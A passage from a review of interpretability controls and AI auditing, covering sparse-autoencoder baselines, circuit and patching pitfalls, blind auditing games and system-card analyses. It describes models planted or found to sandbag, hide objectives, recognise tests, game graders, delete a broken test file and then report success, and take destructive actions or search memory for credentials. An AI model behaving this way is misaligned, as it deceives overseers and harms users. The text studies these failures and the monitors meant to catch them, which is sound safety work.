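- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
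- the same, but keeping the trained matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's starting numbers, so that the same word never looked the same twice

A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored near chance. The reconstruction measures were also similar in many settings.

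One possible reason is that the structure comes from the text. Suppose the starting activations are x = Dz, where z is a long, mostly empty list of properties of the text and D packs it into fewer numbers. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, so an autoencoder may still recover it even though W has computed nothing useful. In small simulations, random networks sometimes made the sparse structure more pronounced. Heap and colleagues do not establish whether preserving or strengthening this structure matters more in transformers.

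They did find one measure that separated the versions. For each feature they computed the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised versions it tended to stay low, so many of their features were probably detectors for one or a few tokens, which are easy to label.

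Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to make a narrower claim about the metrics. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that label scores separated trained models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. Researchers who use the control in later projects have to train and label another autoencoder for each layer they study. The entropy check takes little extra work, since it uses activations they have already collected.

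### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. The encoder's directions determine when each feature is active, and the decoder's directions are what each feature adds to the rebuilt activation. In three control versions, the researchers froze the encoder at random values, froze the decoder at random values, or let the decoder move only a limited distance from its random start.

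They compared the versions on several standard measures. One uses the single feature that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, as a classifier. Another tests whether copying feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Classifying with one feature | Targeted editing |
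|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the version whose decoder was kept near its starting values scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random versions match trained autoencoders. Their headline figures use the best of the three random versions on each measure, and no single version does as well on all of them. In their significance tests, over two models and three layers, the trained autoencoder was better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing.

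The most successful control also had more room to learn than its description suggests. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Such a direction can still have a similarity of

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

with something it has learned. Two unrelated directions in this model's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for 0.31, the classification score fell to 0.64. Guessing scores 0.5, so this version kept about three-fifths of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. Much of the score therefore needs little learning, and only the gap between a trained autoencoder and its controls is good evidence of learned features.

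Accurate reconstruction alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. In one test, researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. The features in this test were independent of one another, unlike those in real text.

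Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as an argument against using them. They ask anyone proposing a new design to train all three controls on the same data. Each run took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so training a new design and its controls would take about 48 GPU-hours, or 144 with three seeds.

A random control should also be as sparse as the autoencoder it is compared with. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that an untrained autoencoder did relatively well on one measure. The researchers think this was because about 9,000 of its features were active at once.

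### Training again from a different seed

A random seed determines an autoencoder's starting weights. If autoencoders recover the features a model really uses, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders with different seeds on the same data in the same order. A program paired each feature with one from another run to maximize the average similarity. The researchers counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both produced it, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

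Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, had only 30 per cent of them in common. For Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, the overlap was 42 per cent. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a given run appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good labels, including one, scored at 0.865, for a feature active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. That feature's similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder could have missed it.

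The amount of overlap depends on the design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders with the older ReLU design, found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU designs and longer training, and less with larger dictionaries. They also learned from Google DeepMind's team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similar features in different layers may partly reflect shared starting weights.

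The best defence of autoencoders comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear:

p = number of other runs with a matching feature / 95

The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. To compare their importance, the researchers removed groups of stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features also responded more often to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their labels, compared with 11.3 per cent of the labels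 for stable features.

Unstable features may still reflect something real, because together they covered similar regions of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differed. For example, the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are at right angles to each other and together cover all of three-dimensional space, just as the ordinary axes do. But none has a similarity above 0.67 with any axis, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all three as missing.

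The 0.75 figure is not directly comparable with the 30 and 42 per cent, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule based only on the decoder. Both studies still give researchers a reason to check that a feature reappears under another seed before using it in an explanation. This check requires a full training run for each extra seed. Only the seed should change, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, whose ten GPT-2 autoencoders were all trained on the same batches in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs and built a new autoencoder from the most stable ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder.

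### Comparison with a probe

Some researchers use autoencoder features to detect something, such as requests with harmful intent. A probe can do the same job by computing a weighted sum of the activations, w · x + b. Training adjusts w and b until the sum separates harmful from harmless examples. In the basic design, an autoencoder feature is also a weighted sum, with negative values set to zero, so a probe could have the same weights. The probe should therefore usually do at least as well as a single feature on the probe's training examples. A feature could still do better on new kinds of request, or when there are few labelled examples.

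Google DeepMind's March 2025 report, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than probes at detecting harmful intent. Korznikov and colleagues cite other 2025 studies in which autoencoders did worse than simple methods at steering a model or generalised poorly to new tasks. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed no advantage for autoencoders over simpler methods.

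Autoencoders may still reveal properties that nobody was looking for, an advantage that these comparisons do not measure. A probe needs labelled examples of a property that somebody has already thought of. *Position*, the 2025 paper on discovery, defends autoencoders on these grounds. A project has to beat a probe at detection only if it claims to have built a detector, not if it claims only a discovery. Running this control takes little extra work, because anyone evaluating a detector already needs labelled examples and can train a probe on some of them.

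### How the ablation changes the score

Circuits raise a similar problem. Wang's team reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when they mean-ablated the heads outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in a different way in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
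|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Insert values from one altered prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every position, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more altered prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts in which the right name comes second, not first | Higher |

Wang's team specified particular connections and positions in their hypothesis. When Miller and colleagues ablated at that level of detail, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

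Even the arithmetic matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first, as Wang's team did, gives

(3 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 100 per cent

Scoring each prompt first and then averaging gives

(75 + 200) / 2 = 137.5 per cent

Scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

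Miller and colleagues also explain why Conmy's team recovered the compiled circuits perfectly only with zero ablation. In the network that computes the share of x's, one connection carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zero destroys the information. The answer key included this connection, but it belongs there only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues matched the key to the kind of ablation, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

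Wang's team averaged within each template, which suits the question of how the model chooses between two names. Zero ablation would also test how the model determines that a name should come next. A score of 87 per cent means little to a reader who does not know which of these was tested. Miller and colleagues list six choices that a paper should state, and found that seven earlier studies had each combined them differently. Testing a finished circuit under several settings takes much less work than tracing it again, and Miller's team released a software library, AutoCircuit, that makes such tests faster.

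### A patch that opens a dormant path

Activation patching can give a false positive when researchers patch only one direction within a component. A direction v is a list of numbers of length 1. To patch along it, a program measures how far the source activation a and the target activation b each extend along v, then adds the difference to the target:

new b = b + (v · a − v · b)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

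hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit normally determines the output, because the output ignores h₁, and h₂, which could affect it, is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 to an input of 3, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden units from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs, which normally has no effect, has made h₂ nonzero.

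The researchers found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They looked at a feed-forward sublayer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang's team had found no important contribution. They used a program to search for the direction that, when patched, best made the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The sublayer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later parts of the model. The researchers split the direction into a disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, and the rest. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream. Further experiments supported the view that this second direction really carries the position signal.

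| What the program patched | Fall in the logit difference | Prompts on which the model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward sublayer | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the sublayer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

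Patching the sublayer's direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole sublayer slightly helped the model. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part was removed, although patching that part alone had no effect. The residual stream's direction kept most of its effect after the same removal. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two communicating components. They also show that editing a fact in a model's weights can work in the same way, so a successful edit does not prove that the model stored the fact there.

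According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. The point is arguable because an equally correct description of the small network's hidden units uses rotated axes. In that description, the suspicious direction carries the input, and the other two axes are a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but note that in a transformer the rotation would have to mix the sublayer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

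*Whose Effect Is It?* adds that even the well-supported direction has a larger effect than patching the whole stream. A successful learned patch can therefore exaggerate what the model does by itself. Limiting the size of the patch would not solve this, because the change is already no larger than the natural difference between the two activations. Patching the whole component and removing the disconnected part are better checks, and each takes only a few more runs.

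### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if a study uses all these controls, its explanation may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, examines this problem, known as identifiability, in a network small enough for a program to test every possible circuit. The network computes XOR, a logic function that is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true.

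An invented network with four hidden units shows how two circuits can both pass.

| a | b | P: a but not b | Q: b but not a | R: a or b | S: a and b | Output: (P + Q + R − S) / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the network answers "true" whenever the output is above 0.25. If a researcher sets R and S to zero, the circuit of P and Q still outputs 0.5 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise, so every answer is right. The researcher could conclude that the network checks for "a but not b" or "b but not a". Another researcher could set P and Q to zero, find that the circuit of R and S also gets every answer right, and conclude that the network checks for "at least one, but not both".

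The completeness test that Wang's team used would show that each circuit omits something, because the full network still works when either pair is knocked out. But the test could not settle every disagreement. Someone might say that R and S count the true inputs and check whether the number is odd. No experiment on this network could distinguish that from checking whether exactly one input is true, because the two are equivalent when there are only two inputs.

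*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests two strategies on a trained network and gives counterexamples to the criteria used in both. One strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes, and the other is to start with an algorithm and look for units that match its steps. A search over formulas of limited size found 56 ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. These are only candidate explanations, and the count doesn't show how many of them successfully explain a single network. The search undercounts the possible explanations because it doesn't consider logical steps spread over several neurons.

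Under Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding, two explanations that always give the same predictions are equally good. But someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses needs a test for which the two explanations predict different results, and there may not be one. In a large model nobody can list all the alternative explanations, so the practical safeguard is to write down at least one serious rival and look for an intervention that would distinguish the two.

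### Controls for a new study

A study needs only the controls that match its claims.

| Control | Failure that motivated it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the feature analysis on a randomised copy of the model | Label scores overlapped for trained and random transformers (Heap and colleagues) | Another autoencoder and set of labels for each layer |
| Train equally sparse autoencoders with random parts | Nearly random directions scored well on standard measures (Korznikov and colleagues) | Three more training runs |
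| Change only the seed, and check that the important features reappear | Two runs on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features (Paulo and Belrose) | A training run for each seed |
| Compare any feature-based detector with a probe | Autoencoders did worse than probes at detecting harmful intent (Google DeepMind) | One small classifier |
| Compare any steering direction with a random vector of the same size | A random direction worked as well as the one RMU's developers had chosen | A few more runs of the model |
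| Report faithfulness under several ablations, with the spread across prompts | The indirect-object circuit's score changed with the test (Miller and colleagues) | One test for each setting |
| Patch the whole component, and remove the disconnected part of a direction | A direction had a large effect in a sublayer that contributed almost nothing (Makelov and colleagues) | A few more patches |
| State a rival explanation and test where the two disagree | Different accounts of an XOR network passed the same tests (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*) | A new experiment designed by hand |

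## Blind audits and examinations of released models

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and a second group investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. The game tests whether the second group can find the fault, whereas controls test only whether a method can mislead its users.

### Auditing games with human teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the auditing game on which later ones build. The researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and then trained it not to reveal this. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That paper's brief summary doesn't give each team's access, the hours it used or what interpretability tools contributed, so it doesn't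 show whether looking inside the model helped. At least two techniques from the 2025 project need no access to activations. In one, the investigator makes the model write the user's next message, and in the other, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. Either can reveal things the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

The game also had no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both harmless models and models that sandbagged, which means hiding their real ability on a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some evaluations, and three were benign but could have odd, harmless habits. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and which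 were benign.

The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, or 32 per model, not counting the time it spent preparing its methods. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three benign models as sandbagging. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. It identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but its final score was two out of five, the same as it would have got by labelling every model as sandbagging without examining any of them.

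The probes did better than the methods that relied on the models' text. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they raised false alarms, and the team had trouble calibrating and validating them, so it could not tell which readings to trust. Further training was the most effective detection method. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although it sometimes improved benign models too.

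After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and other probes, already knowing the answers. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that success in such an analysis is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. They also could not estimate how often any method works, because they had one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

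People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flattered every user, one secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours by training some copies of the model on example conversations and others on invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

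The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to give ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them matched. The agent made 16 attempts at each target with each tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with chat alone. The best tools used no activations. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results. Success rates with these tools were 58.0 per cent for plain-text continuation, 53.2 per cent for writing the user's messages, and 51.6 per cent for prefilling, in which the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer.

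Five of the tools used the target model's internals. Two were steering vectors, and the others were sparse autoencoder features, a model trained to describe activations in words, and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer as if it were the last. The average effect of these five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average change in success when the agent had a tool that uses internals |
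|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitating discreet answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Favouring discreet answers and penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Favouring discreet answers and penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent followed up on them.

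The prompting tools' lead came mainly from models trained on documents, which readily reproduce such text when asked to continue a passage. On the hardest models, in the last row of the table, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Sparse autoencoders did have one clear success, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when users discussed particular laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 when it could see the features, because features for AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts each. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so it was a favourable case.

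In another model, which wrote code that passed tests without solving the problem, the tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was close to the answer, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. More evidence could make the agent worse. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts with chat alone, but in only 37 when it also had summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program. With the summaries, the agent followed up what it had read and explored less for itself.

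Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. Their scores therefore measure both the tools and Haiku 4.5's use of them. A person who saw the programming feature might have guessed what to test next.

### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognise its tests?

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check an audit's findings against what they planted, but the behaviour may not resemble a fault that develops during ordinary training. Developers who examine a model before release are looking for faults that did develop in training, but they have no known answer to check their findings against. They publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests.

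Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the steering experiment that Google DeepMind later used as its main example of useful interpretability. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests, even when it did not mention this.

To find what changed during training, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model, checked that it still worked on others, and ranked its features by how much their activation grew between an early snapshot and the final model. Features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among the ten that grew most on several misalignment tests. On one set of tests, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have activated the features.

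They also exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If a token's logit rose from 3 to 5, then at α = 1 the amplified logit is 7. Statements that a scenario was a test appeared more often in the amplified model's answers, and often earlier.

For the causal test, the researchers used 100 prompts that tempt a model to do something wrong for its own benefit. They steered the model away from each of 14 directions related to testing or fiction. Ten were autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Steering away from any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The largest effect was the rise in misaligned actions that Google DeepMind cites, from zero to 8 or 9 per cent. For most directions, the rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1 and 5 per cent. Steering with ten random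 features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions.

The random features are a good control for the ten chosen features but a weaker one for the four prompt-pair directions, whose strengths varied. The effect also depended on the test. Steering produced at most a few misaligned actions on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and none on a set about financial crime.

To learn whether the features also mattered without steering, the researchers used the four that had grown during training to predict which of 1,000 ordinary answers from the early snapshot would be misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance.

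The final model's answers to more than 80 per cent of the 100 prompts mentioned being tested, so much of the initial suspicion could have come from reading them, without interpretability. The steering added evidence that recognising the tests affected the model's behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly, but not entirely, because it recognised tests. It found no growth in features for deception, though it called these experiments "far from airtight". It was also somewhat reassured that the steered model did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 of the 100 prompts. A difference of two or three prompts is too small to show which model was better on this test.

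### Monitoring and steering Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a wider use of interpretability. Researchers chose features for worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each sampled training transcript. They flagged a transcript if the activation was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Even if 100,000 transcripts were no different from the reference set, the researchers would still flag about 1,000 of them for each feature. A program based on Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then read the most worrying groups.

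In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score, while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had to delete files but had no tool for doing so because of a set-up mistake, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it planned this. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but did not train the model directly on the feature activations.

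The researchers also wanted to know why early versions sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete. They took records of such cases from Anthropic's use of its programming tool, Claude Code, and cut each record off just before the destructive action. They then let the model continue with and without steering.

| Directions added | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
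|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Cautious, perfectionist, analytical | More | Fewer |

The effect of the emotional directions surprised the researchers, and it also appeared without steering. In similar transcripts, the directions for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. Together, the two results are better evidence than the steering result alone.

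One experiment showed how a plausible label can mislead. A feature labelled as representing unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to continue rather than search more. Weakening it also reduced the search, but the model tried ordinary methods instead. The researchers think that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it.

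The researchers did not test some other interpretations this way. In one training transcript, the model deleted a test file that its change had broken, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A second model, trained to describe activations in words, repeatedly produced phrases about grading, but the autoencoder had no active feature for grading. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they recurred at many positions, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That could be right, but such descriptions can include invented details, and the researchers did not test whether the supposed reasoning about a grader affected the model's behaviour.

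The researchers used the same kind of description for their main estimate of how often the model recognised a test without saying so. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned testing, they found some sign of recognition, usually unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated audits, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 per cent. They found signs of recognition in only seven of about 2,700 turns from internal use of Claude Code. The results of a separate probe matched the descriptions only weakly, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The difference between the audits and internal use may also be exaggerated, because the audits more often involved high stakes.

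When the researchers steered an early version away from recognising tests, it cooperated with misuse more often, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. They used a better control than the Sonnet 4.5 study did, building the comparison directions from prompt pairs too, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

The steering experiments and the work on destructive actions used early versions of the model. The researchers also found two cases in which an early version hid what it had done, but they did not observe this in the final version. The card explains some behaviour in versions that Anthropic did not release, so applying those explanations to the released model requires assuming that the same mechanisms survived the remaining training. Neither card's interpretability chapter gives the hours the work took.

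Models' ability to recognise tests has remained a concern. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, largely appear to distinguish evaluations from real use, with modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Reading unspoken words

The Jacobian lens, a newer method, produces ordinary words directly, so researchers have no features to label. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either now or later.

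The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the last. The Jacobian lens corrects for the differences. For each layer l, a program measures how a small change in the residual stream at position t affects the final stream at the same or a later position, t′, and averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

Jˡ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

word scores = softmax(U × norm(Jˡhˡ))

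Here hˡ is the activation to be read, norm is the model's normalisation step, U is the unembedding, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The effect is averaged across many contexts to capture what the activation tends to do, since its effect on a single prompt would depend on what the model happened to be doing.

A researcher reads the result as a table showing the top word for each layer and position. In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At one position in the copied sentence, the lists of top words moved from "arithmetic" through "nine" to "seven" in successive layers, then switched to the next piece of the sentence. The lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers and contain only single-token words.

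To test the readings, the researchers exchanged one word's direction for another's. They asked the model to think of a sport, and just before it answered "Soccer" the lens showed the same word. If v₁ and v₂ are the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", V is the matrix with these two columns, and c holds the amounts of each in the activation h, the swap is

new h = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. Amounts of 3 and 0.5 would become 0.5 and 3, and everything at right angles to the two directions would stay the same. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

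Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly to be expected, since they built the lens from effects on the model's output. They therefore devised a harder test, splitting the model's full representation of a concept into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same strength.

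| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Pure lens directions | 88% |
| Lens part of the full representation | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

When the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the lens directions in later layers, the remainder's effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model's reports depend on the part of the activations that the lens can read, although that part is only a small share of what the activations contain.

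The method is also relevant to audits. In a model trained to appeal to the biases of reward models, the lists contained "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, they contained "secretly" and "trick". Anyone who knows the planted fault can see that these are the right words, but a blind investigator would have to notice them among the lists for every layer and position. AuditBench's agent often failed at this step.

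Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Two of them, the neuroscientists whose theory inspired it, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) that the paper was still changing during their exchanges, partly in response to their questions. This is closer scrutiny than a system card usually shows, but it is not a replication. Outsiders can try the lens on open models. Neuronpedia hosts readings for some of them, and *J-Space*, a Hugging Face post, reproduces a small example.

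### Planted faults and real models

Because the faults in an audit are planted, researchers can count how many are missed, but the miss rate may be different for naturally occurring faults. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and nobody knows which kind a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training tends to leave traces that are easy to read in the activations. If so, the test conditions favoured tools that use model internals, but these tools still did worse than the best prompting.

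A system card has no comparable count, because Anthropic presents only a few flagged training episodes out of many more and has no answer key to show how many harmful ones the features missed. The steering results are stronger evidence than the flagged examples because they could have turned out differently. But Anthropic also chose the prompts, directions and steering strengths, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Outsiders can download the models from AuditBench and the sandbagging game and rerun those tests, but only Anthropic can record the activations needed for the experiments on Claude.

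A developer could narrow this gap by planting a known fault in a copy of the model it is about to release and asking staff who don't know what the fault is to look for it with their usual tools. The fault would still be artificial, but the exercise would give a miss rate for the same investigators working on nearly the same model.

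## Trials of AI systems that do the analysis

Language models have written labels for neurons since 2023, and Cammarata has AI agents run many of his experiments. Researchers have since tried to have AI systems do more of the work, including grouping the features in an attribution graph, explaining a whole circuit and checking finished research. Few of these trials had people do the same task under the same conditions, which makes the AI systems' scores harder to interpret.

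### Annotating attribution graphs

Reading an attribution graph takes a person one to two hours, and much of that goes into labelling features and grouping them into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this step to GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. They used Hanna's circuit-tracer library to make graphs of Gemma 2 2B, and GPT-5 mini then did the following:

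1. It described each feature, based on five passages that activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses.
2. It read the prompt and the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, and sorted the relevant ones into named supernodes.
3. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50.
4. It merged duplicate supernodes, dropped irrelevant ones and moved misplaced features.

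This cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a description of a supernode and picked which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67 per cent of the time for groups made by people, 81 per cent for automatic groups of similar size and 22 per cent for random groups. In another test, the model picked the passages that activate a supernode's features, and it scored 82 per cent for both the human and automatic groups.

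Scores on the feature test depend partly on how well the descriptions of grouped features match. This favours the program, which groups features by their descriptions, while people sometimes group them for other reasons. For example, Lindsey's team put a "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan supernode, a choice that would probably lose points on this test.

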